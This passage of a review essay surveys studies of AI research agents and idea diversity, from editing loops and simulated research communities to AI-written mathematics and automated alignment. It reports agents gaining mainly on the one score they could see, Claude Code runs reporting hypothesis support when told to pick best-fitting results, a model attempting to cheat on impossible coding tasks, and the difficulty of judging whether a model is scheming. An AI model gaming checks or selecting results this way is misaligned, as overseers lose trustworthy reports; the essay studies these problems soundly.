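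Their explanation is that the loop favours whatever is both common and reliable. If $\pi(c)$ is the share of proposals of kind $c$, and $\alpha(c)$ is the fraction of those that raise the score, then the share of kind $c$ among the edits the loop keeps is proportional to

$$\pi(c)\,\alpha(c)$$

Suppose 60% of proposals are small adjustments, of which 30% succeed, and 40% are structural changes, of which 10% succeed. If the agent keeps the successful edits, 82% of them are small adjustments. It sees these edits when it proposes new ones, so it proposes even more small adjustments. This can happen even if the largest improvements would have come from structural changes.

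Along with this narrowing, scores on benchmarks not used in the loop improved only 41% as much as the loop's own score.

The remedy has three parts. The agent proposes eight edits at a time and a program picks one at random, weighting each by $1/p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the share of recently kept edits that are of the same kind. A kind that makes up 5% of those edits gets ten times the weight of one that makes up 50%. The program also discards any edit whose description closely resembles one of the last 200 it kept. Every ten rounds, it tests the model on separate benchmarks and undoes recent work if the loop's score is too far above the benchmark scores.

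With all three parts, the improvement on unused benchmarks rose to 74% of the improvement in the loop's score, which improved almost as much as before. The regular testing alone could have produced this, so He and colleagues tried the parts separately. Testing alone gave 62%, and the two parts that promote variety gave 67% without using any outside benchmark. Variety therefore seems to have improved the results by itself, which no other study discussed here can show.

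Simpler remedies were less effective. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, barely slowed the narrowing. A reward for covering more kinds of ideas gave 55%. GPT-5.2 and an open Llama model narrowed just as Claude did.

Edits picked at random from a list the model wrote at the start raised the loop's score only about half as much as the ordinary loop did, but far more of that improvement carried over to the separate benchmarks. Multiplying the published figures shows that random edits gave between 81% and 98% of the ordinary loop's improvement on those benchmarks, depending on the task. So most of what the agent gained by learning from its results was a better score on the one test it could see.

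Most conditions had only three runs, and all the models being trained were small. The ordinary loop narrowed further in a single run of 1,000 rounds, so more rounds alone don't seem to fix the problem.

### Giving different people different ideas

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* deals with suggestions to human researchers. Repetition was mild in its pilot with 24 researchers. Two pairs of people received nearly the same idea, both times about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

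The pilot also showed why a system can't simply give the ideas to different researchers. A language model rated how well each idea suited each researcher, on a scale from zero to one. Ideas averaged 0.765 for their intended researchers and 0.594 for the others. Most of the difference came from whether the researcher could carry out the idea and judge the relevant literature.

The main test used 95 AI researchers. Claude Haiku wrote five ideas for each, and a program chose one per person, picking at each step the idea $d$ for researcher $r$ with the highest value of

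$$A(r,d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \text{sim}(d,d')$$

Here $A$ is the fit, $S$ is the set of ideas already chosen for other people, sim is the similarity between two ideas, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for repetition. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, an idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.7 to one already chosen scores 0.66. An idea with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.68, so the program ranks it higher.

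Compared with giving everyone their best-fitting idea, this lowered the average similarity between each idea and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608. This modest increase in variety barely changed the average fit, as rated by a language model, which went from 0.774 to 0.773. When Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, wrote the ideas and everyone got their best fit, the ideas were slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.689.

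Sixteen experienced researchers also compared sets of ideas without knowing their source, and preferred the system's sets more often than those from a simple prompt. But nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the study shows that they were more varied but not that they would lead to better research.

The measure of fit also brings back some of the difficulty of switching fields that AI was supposed to remove. An idea scores lower if it requires "an unrelated technical paradigm", which is reasonable when a person has to do the work. But it means an experimenter would almost never receive a suggestion to work on the tiling problem, however neglected it was.

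### Asking agents what everyone takes for granted

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, come closest to telling agents outright to leave the mainstream. In their simulated research community, Station, six agents built on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a research question but no score. They choose their own projects, run experiments and publish papers for one another over 300 turns.

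Every 50 turns, each agent must review its own work in the role of an outside expert, using one of 11 prompts that the system picks. Under one prompt, the reviewer considers whether the agent is following the crowd, names up to three assumptions that all the agents rely on without question, and advises the agent on how to depart from them. The agent is then supposed to challenge at least one of these assumptions by experiment. Du and Chung also added a supervisor agent, which keeps each of the others on its chosen project for at least 60 turns and may not suggest projects itself.

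Station was tested on three questions from recent machine-learning papers, with the papers' findings hidden from its agents. The agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex, running as a team of agents, and between 14.4% and 20.6% for AI Scientist-v2, depending on the model. On one of the questions, removing both the reviews and the supervisor lowered Station's result from 75.8% to 57.9%.

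Du and Chung never tested the prompt to question shared assumptions on its own, so we don't know how much of this came from it. If the system picked evenly among its prompts, only about eight of the 92 reviews they analysed used that one. After 71.7% of the reviews, the agents ran experiments that deepened or checked what they were already doing. The reviews and the supervisor probably helped mainly by making agents persist, which can be valuable but is nearly the opposite of changing direction.

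A general request for variety doesn't seem to be enough. The Codex team's instructions also called for diverse approaches and told the lead agent to steer converging agents towards underexplored approaches, yet the team recovered far less. The two systems differ in many other ways, though.

The test was also a poor measure of departure from the mainstream, because agents got credit only for findings that human researchers had already published. An agent that rejected a common assumption and discovered something else would have scored nothing. Du and Chung also had an author of one of the original papers rate 24 proposals that went beyond that paper. Three-quarters got 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for concentrating on minor details. These are one person's ratings, but they suggest that proposing something new was not the agents' main difficulty.

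### Agents that varied without being told to

Not every experiment finds narrowing. In an earlier project, 73 teams of social scientists used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026) had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, each test the same hypothesis on the same data 20 times, and compared their analyses with those of 20 of the human teams.

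Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the statistical models behind the estimates on 174 choices, such as which countries to include, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. Two of Claude Code's models typically had a similarity of about 0.45, as did two human models. Claude Code's main analyses put both the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving into the same model, which none of the 342 human models did.

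The evidence for Codex is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Codex matched the humans in the number of models it produced, but its models were much more alike, with a typical similarity of 0.70. Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries, which had caused much of the disagreement among the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's.

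Claude Code's results show that agents do not always settle on one method. The agents may have chosen different methods because they had no score to raise and could not see one another's work, so nothing rewarded them for converging. Trying many specifications is also normal practice in this kind of analysis.

Trying a wider range of methods can make it easier to reach a convenient conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code runs that reported support for it rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The share changed much less for Codex. Anyone who asks agents for a wider range of methods should probably decide beforehand how to draw a conclusion from the results.

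Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, instead found varied methods and similar answers. Sixteen sessions of the same model each had a week to search a database of 12,499 porous crystals for the best material for storing methane. No two sessions began with the same five actions. Some trained a model to predict promising candidates, some ran quick, rough simulations of as many crystals as possible, and others worked through the crystals a few at a time or altered them to make new ones. Each session examined between about 100 and 5,000 crystals.

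Despite this, eleven sessions reported the same copper-based material as a leading candidate. Kim independently measured a large part of the database, and that material ranked first. Each of the nine best materials in Kim's ranking also appeared in at least one session's report. Such agreement is not evidence of lock-in, since a well-defined question may have one right answer, which good methods should find.

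However, in fifteen of the sixteen sessions the agent ranked another material even higher, and that material's database entry was wrong. Whoever prepared the entry had removed charged ions along with the solvent, leaving empty space that looked like room for methane. In the remaining session, the agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined the entry. In at least ten sessions, the agent recorded something odd about the material but took it as the reason the material performed so well. In one session, it worked out that the charges in the file didn't balance, then assumed that the missing ions were there.

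Extra checking didn't help either. Kim made half the sessions pass a set of checks. All eight of these sessions reproduced their final figure, compared with one of the other eight. But seven of the eight checked sessions still chose the faulty entry, so their calculations started from a false premise even though they were reproducible.

### What the remedies need

| What it takes | What researchers tried | Effect on variety | Effect on results |
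|---|---|---|---|
| A changed prompt | Periodic reviews in Station, together with a supervisor | Not measured | More findings recovered, but nobody tested the prompt alone |
| A different model | Other models to propose edits; a stronger model to write ideas | No cure; the stronger model repeated itself slightly more | No improvement shown |
| A different rule for choosing ideas | Favouring rare kinds of edit and rejecting near-copies | Much less narrowing | Larger gains on unused benchmarks |
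| A different rule for choosing ideas | Penalising repetition among suggestions to 95 researchers | Fewer near-duplicates | Unknown, since nobody carried out the ideas |
| A person who knows other options | Short human hints in Anthropic's April experiment | Much less narrowing | Much higher score, with one team of each kind |

Changing the rule for choosing ideas is the best-supported approach, and it needs no expert while it runs. The judge that rejected familiar proposals in the August alignment study worked in a similar way, though its effect on results was mixed. But such a rule can only choose among ideas the model produces, and people still have to decide what counts as a different kind of idea. He et al. drew their nine categories of ideas from 187 edits in the public logs of other research loops, so they describe what agents already do.

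Switching models looks like the least promising remedy. Station did mix models from three companies, but Du and Chung didn't test whether the mixture helped.

A person can suggest an option that the model would hardly ever propose, so human suggestions are the natural remedy for a neglected paradigm. But almost by definition, few people know a neglected subject well, and a funder may not know which of them to ask.

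### Why this says little about paradigms

Let $F$ be the framing of a problem and $M$ the method. The total variety of a body of research then splits into two parts:

$$H(F,M) = H(F) + H(M \mid F)$$

The first term, $H(F)$, is the entropy of the framings, and the second is the average entropy of methods within a framing. The experimenters mostly fixed the framing by supplying the score, the database or the hypothesis. In the editing loops, for instance, $H(F)$ stayed at zero, so the remedy could only raise the second term.

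A rule favouring rare ideas could eventually select a new framing, but the loop would not keep it. Suppose an agent trying to reduce emergent misalignment offers a better definition of the problem once in every 1,000 proposals. At eight proposals a round, there is about a 91% chance that it will do so at least once in 300 rounds, and the rule would then very likely select the definition. The loop would still discard it, because a definition doesn't change how a model answers the test questions.

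Station has no such score, so its agents had more room to rethink the question. But the prompt about shared assumptions limits them to "technical assumptions within existing method classes" and discourages anything too broad or abstract. These limits are sensible for getting an experiment done quickly, but they also exclude the assumptions that separate one paradigm from another.

In the faulty crystal case, sixteen varied searches gave no protection against an error in the material they all started from, and their agreement made the error look like a discovery. Twenty different ways of training a model to do better on a deception benchmark would have the same weakness if the benchmark measured the wrong thing. Du and Chung could delete the one sentence in their prompt that imposes the restriction, and rerunning Station without it would test paradigm diversity more directly than any of these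 experiments did.

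## What happened to the range of topics when scientists adopted AI tools

The experiments with research agents lasted days or weeks and covered a few tasks at a time. Scientists have used AI as a tool for decades, so its effects on whole fields are easier to study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists who used AI had more successful careers, but the papers that used it covered a slightly narrower range of topics than other papers.

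### Finding the papers that used AI

The study, published in *Nature*, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where much of the work develops AI methods instead of applying them.

Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, along with a random sample of other papers. They then used the model to find more venues that mostly published AI work, and used papers from those venues for a second round of training. Experts checked 1,320 papers, with three judging each one. Against their majority verdicts, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and misses lower the score.

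The model found 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. The definition of AI is broad, and the most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique older than the electronic computer. But the model misses papers by researchers who planned a study with a chatbot and didn't mention it in the abstract.

### Better careers for the people who used AI

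Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

These ratios greatly exaggerate how much AI helped scientists' careers. Scientists who publish more have more chances to use AI at least once, so they are more likely to be counted as AI users. In a supplementary test, Hao and colleagues matched scientists who took up AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were getting 24% more citations a year and publishing about 10% more papers. That is still a good reason to use AI, but the increase in papers is far smaller than a tripling.

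AI papers were also less disruptive, meaning that later authors who cited an AI paper were more likely to also cite the work it built on. AI papers mostly seem to have advanced existing lines of research.

### A narrower range of topics

To measure the spread of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The *knowledge extent* of a set of papers is the distance from their average position to the furthest paper:

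$$\text{KE} = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$, $c$ is the average position and $n$ is the number of papers. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each discipline, compared their extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

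If the furthest of 1,000 ordinary papers were 12 units from the centre, the furthest AI paper would be about 11.4 units away. ERR Novaator's *Uuring*, on the Estonian public broadcaster's science site, reported that AI papers covered 4.6% fewer fields, but the 4.6% refers to this distance, not to the number of fields.

The figure may also understate how crowded research that uses AI is, because it depends only on the position of one outlying paper out of 1,000. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) uses a more intuitive measure, the share of papers on a field's five most popular topics. In most fields, this share was 20 percentage points higher for papers that used AI.

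Hao and colleagues also report that AI adoption reduced scientists' engagement with one another by 22%. They measured engagement by how often the later papers citing a given paper also cited each other. If ten papers cite the same work, there are 45 possible citations among them. If nine of those citations were made, engagement would be 20%, and a 22% fall would leave about seven.

They interpret this as a sign that AI research forms "lonely crowds" around popular results, but it may also have a less worrying explanation. Papers that cite an AI paper cover an area 3.46% wider than papers that cite other work, and people in distant areas have less reason to cite each other. A method useful to both cardiologists and geologists would produce the same pattern.

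### Why AI-assisted work gathers where data are plentiful

Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to AI methods' need for data, which leads the people who use them to move to topics with plenty of it. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, describes a loop in comments that ERR Novaator relays from *Science*. Scientists build huge datasets for popular problems, the datasets make AI easy to use on those problems, and even more researchers then take them up.

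To test this, Hao and colleagues counted how often papers on each topic used words such as "data" and "dataset", and compared that count with the share of the topic's papers that used AI. The correlation was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 after that. Neither a topic's funding priority nor the earlier impact of its papers had a correlation with AI use above 0.1.

This is reasonable evidence that abundant data leads scientists to use AI on a topic, but much weaker evidence that it explains the narrowing. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in AI use between topics. Hao and colleagues also divided topics into ten tiers by how much data they had, and AI papers still covered a narrower range within every tier. If abundant data fully explained the narrowing, most of the gap between AI and non-AI papers should have disappeared within tiers.

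Some of the gap may come from shared vocabulary. Two abstracts that both describe a neural network will probably lie closer together than two that don't, whatever their subjects. *When AI Meets Science* offers some evidence against this explanation, since papers that used other methods were about as varied in topic as papers with no identifiable method. But "other methods" covers many techniques, and papers that share a single technique, such as electron microscopy, would be a fairer comparison.

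### Whether AI caused the narrowing

The study mainly compares AI papers with other papers, not a field before and after it adopted AI, although according to its abstract AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole very much unless they also changed what everyone else worked on.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists chose for themselves whether and where to use AI, whereas the deaths of star scientists gave Azoulay and colleagues something close to a natural experiment. The matched comparison of careers helps to estimate AI's effect on productivity, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed topic because of AI.

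Most of the evidence also predates language models. About 12% of the papers, or 4.8 million, come from 2023 or later. The results for those years point in the same direction, but Hao and colleagues treat them as preliminary. The study therefore mainly covers scientists who trained models on their own data, rather than scientists who asked a chatbot what to study.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers before and after language models arrived. Topic diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics after 2022. In the health and life sciences it was already falling and fell faster after 2022, although much of the similarity between papers came from their format. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also reports narrowing in medicine, after an initial expansion. The evidence for a recent narrowing is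 therefore strongest in medicine and weak in physics, which may be closer to theoretical alignment work.

Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) points out that a narrower range of topics might not be a bad thing. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help with replication and produce practical solutions sooner. They also found almost no correlation between how widely a subfield's papers ranged across topics and how disruptive or highly cited those papers were. They take this as a sign that variety does no harm, but it isn't evidence that variety helps either.

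More capable AI could have the opposite effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two theoretical models by Gans in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. In these models, moderately good AI makes incremental work easier, so scientists do more of it, and only sufficiently capable AI leads them to pursue more novel research.

### Benchmarks as alignment's version of rich data

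People chose the topics of these papers, so the study is mostly evidence about the incentives scientists face and provides little evidence about the narrow range of ideas that models propose by themselves. It is relevant to the institutional barriers to switching topics, which remain when an agent replaces a researcher.

Evans's loop could also operate in alignment, where the nearest equivalent of a rich dataset is a ready benchmark. A well-known failure such as sycophancy gets benchmarks, agents work on it because those benchmarks exist, and their papers make it better known.

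Zhicheng Lin of Yonsei University, also quoted by ERR Novaator, suggests building better datasets in areas where scientists have made little use of AI. In alignment research, the equivalent would be writing benchmarks for neglected problems. That could widen the range of experiments using fairly few resources, but it would do little for problems that nobody knows how to score.

The *Nature* study excluded the two fields closest to alignment, so the size of the effect it found shouldn't be applied to alignment research. Evidence on computer science is only beginning to appear. A preprint by Lu, Bao and colleagues, described in *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026), suggests that major AI breakthroughs concentrate attention on the winning approaches. This effect comes from the appeal of a successful idea rather than the use of AI as a tool, but it probably also applies to alignment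 researchers who study language models.

### A simulated community with one adviser

A field might also narrow because everyone in it consults the same AI system. Messeri and Crockett (2024) warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* of scientific monocultures, in which certain methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the alternatives. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) used a simulation in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* to find out when advice from one system would produce a monoculture, and when that advice would do harm.

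Each simulated community has 100 research teams working on the same problem. A team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, so there are about a million possible strategies. In drug discovery, for example, one decision might be which animal to test on and another which program to use for predicting toxicity. A strategy $d$ has the value

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i(d_i; S_i)$$

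where $N$ is 20 and $\phi_i$ is the payoff from decision $i$. That payoff depends on the decision itself, $d_i$, and on a set $S_i$ of other decisions, nine of them in the main results. The simulation draws the payoffs at random. Because the decisions interact, a team can reach a point where no single change helps, even though a much better strategy exists.

In each round, a team has a 10% chance of looking at the teams it is connected to and copying the best one if that would be an improvement. Otherwise it either asks the AI for advice or tries changing one decision within its own expertise, which covers ten of the 20 decisions in the main results. The team keeps only changes that help. The AI can advise only on the ten computational decisions.

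Fazelpour and colleagues measured success by the average value of the teams' strategies once the community had settled. They measured diversity by counting the decisions on which each pair of teams differed, averaging over all pairs, and summing over time. They ran every setting 1,000 times and compared three kinds of AI advice with no AI.

| Advice | What a team receives | Computational decisions mostly separate from the rest | Computational decisions closely tied to the rest |
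|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The computational decisions of the most successful team | Better results at low to moderate use | No real gain, and harm at high use |
| Randomised | The computational decisions of a random team from the top tenth | Better results, even at high use | No real gain, and harm at high use |
| Personalised | The one computational change that would help this team most | Better results, but a smaller gain | Much better results |

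Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average. This did no harm when the computational decisions could be settled separately, because the teams were converging on good choices. When the decisions were closely tied together, the advice often didn't fit. For example, if the leading team tests on mice and uses a program suited to mouse data, a team that tests on fish is advised to use the same program, finds that it doesn't help, and wastes a round it could have used to explore.

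Even good advice could make teams converge too early. When each team could explore 15 of the 20 decisions on its own, giving every team the same advice sped up progress at first but often led to a worse final result. Teams that could explore only five still benefited slightly. A shared adviser is therefore a greater risk for a field of capable researchers.

The uniform adviser works much like the shared forum in the August alignment study, where agents could copy methods that were scoring well. If the analogy holds, a forum is safest when a method's success depends little on the rest of a team's approach.

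Personalised advice preserved diversity at low rates of use, or even increased it slightly, because different teams received different suggestions. But the comparison with uniform advice favours it, because the personalised adviser has exact information about how much each possible change would help, while the uniform one only copies what has worked for somebody else. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a version that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse. No existing system has anything close to the personalised adviser's information about which changes would help, least of all in a subject with few papers. The simulated teams can also tell immediately whether a suggestion is good, so bad advice only wastes their time.

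In the simulation, personalised advice helped most when teams focused their own exploration on the decisions the AI couldn't advise on. The equivalent in alignment would be for researchers to move towards problems without benchmarks as agents took over the problems that have them. This would be harder in practice than in the simulation, where teams have the necessary expertise from the start.

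## Research that no automatic score can judge

Anthropic gave AI agents sycophancy as a research problem, but nobody can do the same with agent foundations, because no benchmark could score the results. Agents might still make neglected paradigms easier to explore, depending on which part of the work takes the most effort. Some of the work is writing proofs, which a computer can check. The rest is choosing concepts, such as what it should mean for one agent to trust another, and no program can test whether a choice is good.

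Most theoretical agendas need both definitions and proofs. For the tiling problem, someone has to define trust and then prove that an agent can trust a successor as strong as itself. AI systems became very good at proofs in 2026, but there is much weaker evidence that they can choose definitions.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of OpenAI's chatbot. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results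 from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites *Scientific American*.

The money involved can be very small. In August OpenAI announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing mathematical problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a statement in which the company estimated that the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) needed to find these results would cost roughly $2,000 in total. That figure presumably leaves out failed attempts on other problems, and people still had to prepare the manuscripts with the model's help.

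This is very much what the cheap-exploration argument predicts, since a company can try thousands of problems and keep whatever works.

How often it works is unknown. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, as International Business Times notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

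Not all the published results are right either. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main ones have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript. The company also revised fourteen others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

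The most encouraging case for neglected research came later in October, when OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its model had proved that the theory rests on sound mathematics, which is half of a problem with a $1 million prize. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said Balaban's programme had no obvious fatal flaw but was very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

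If Witten is right, a promising approach went undeveloped for more than thirty years because too few people were able and willing to do the work, and an AI system then did it. Parts of alignment theory may be in the same position. Three researchers working on an agenda could have a good plan and a long list of unproved lemmas, and AI agents might get through the list in a week.

They would probably help less where there is no plan. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts, and Witten thinks it has no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. He guesses that a solution is pretty far off, though he admits this guess might look foolish later. Agent foundations has little existing literature, so many of its problems may be more like this half.

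It is also unclear who chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model poses problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, models can already find questions as well as answer them, which would be strong evidence against the view that agents only work on problems people give them.

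Those questions may still not be worth asking. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### What a proof checker can't confirm

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, but people still have to decide whether the code represents what they care about.

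A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a discrepancy of this kind in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the error is probably harmless, but the computer had checked a different argument from the one mathematicians were reading.

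For Yang–Mills, five physicists checked that the formal version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. They accepted the result but said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. They could accept it because people had already agreed on what a solution had to prove.

Alignment theory rarely has such a statement. Suppose a model proves in Lean that every agent of some type $K$ can safely approve a successor as strong as itself. In symbols, with $T(A)$ meaning that agent $A$ can do this, the theorem is

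$$\forall A \in K,\; T(A)$$

This looks like a solution to the tiling problem, but it isn't one if the definition of $K$ contains a hidden contradiction. In that case no agent belongs to $K$, so any statement about all agents in $K$ is vacuously true. Lean would accept the proof of this theorem, and it would also accept a proof that no agent in $K$ can safely approve a successor.

A more likely failure is a definition that fits some agents but none of the systems anyone will build. The theorem would then be correct and meaningful but irrelevant to alignment, and formal checking would not reveal the problem.

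People also don't necessarily learn anything from a verified proof. OpenAI's October release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. A day later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years, found the manuscript unclear and full of unexplained references to earlier work.

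A mathematician can at least add a theorem to a list of known facts, but in alignment theory most of the benefit often comes from understanding the result. Löb's theorem, for instance, is useful to people working on the tiling problem because it shows what a better notion of trust would have to avoid.

Agents could still speed up that kind of learning. A theorist might write ten candidate definitions of trust and have a model try to prove or refute the desired consequence of each. A refutation that now takes a month could take an afternoon, and the theorist would learn which definitions to drop. The theorist would still have to supply candidates worth testing and decide whether a surviving definition captured anything important.

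### Tasks on which people's judgement is flawed

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why this last kind of decision is hard to automate. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people are good at deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they can't write down the rule. The paper is mainly about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

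Before a company deploys a new model, automated alignment research would have to provide a trustworthy estimate of the probability that the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. Nobody can safely find out by deploying the model where it could do serious damage. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about whether the new model is scheming.

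They also have to combine the evidence, which is harder than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but share a hidden assumption about how models work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start out even and that each result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the ten results are independent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{results})}{P(\text{scheming} \mid \text{results})} = 1 \times 2^{10} = 1024$$

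and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If the papers all stand or fall with the same assumption, they count as little more than one result. The odds are then about two to one, and the probability of scheming is 33%. Every paper could be correct up to its stated uncertainty, and the overall assessment would still be wrong by a factor of more than 300.

People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human alignment research contains similar errors, but give five reasons to expect those in AI research to be harder to find:

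- Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes no person would, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, where the model under test can read it.
- Agents that share weights and training data tend to be wrong together.
- There is far more research to review, and so more hidden connections between results.
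- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Physicists eventually abandoned the ether because experiments kept contradicting it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes this way, since the experiment that exposes an overconfident safety assessment could be the deployment of a dangerous model. Agents would therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train them. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they would need to be able to judge the hard task to know whether it had. Or they could split a hard task into easier parts, as in proposals where two AI systems debate and a person judges one step. But some of the parts would still need judgement, and existing schemes have no good way to combine correlated parts.

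Another important task of this kind, according to a footnote, is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. If that is correct, people can't simply look at what agents produce and correct the balance between directions, because their judgement of that balance is unreliable.

The argument applies most strongly to deployment and less strongly to exploration. A bad safety assessment could be catastrophic, while a bad definition of trust usually wastes an afternoon of a theorist's time. A funder who wants agents to search a neglected paradigm doesn't need them to be right the first time, as long as a reader can pick out the good ideas with reasonable effort.

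Some of the five reasons also depend on how developers train agents. If a proof checker supplies the reward, training doesn't reward a model for learning which false proofs people find convincing, so the formal half of alignment theory partly avoids the problem. The problem remains when choosing definitions, because expert approval may be the only reward available.

The comparison with human researchers rests mostly on reasoning about mechanisms. Bowkis and colleagues do cite results on current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 attempting to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but researchers caught these failures, and the tasks had fairly clear answers. Undetected errors are hard to count, so it isn't known whether agents are worse than people in this respect, or by how much. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on finished research they can't have seen, because the answers are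 already known.

### Two open questions and no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test. They took the central questions from two machine-learning papers submitted to a conference but not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

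One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is getting data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, and processors for its experiments. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents no hints about which approach to take.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. With almost no help, the agents had done all the engineering, run hundreds of hours of experiments and written literature reviews that impressed the authors. Their starting hypotheses were sensible and close to the authors' own, but nearly everything else that depended on judgement went wrong.

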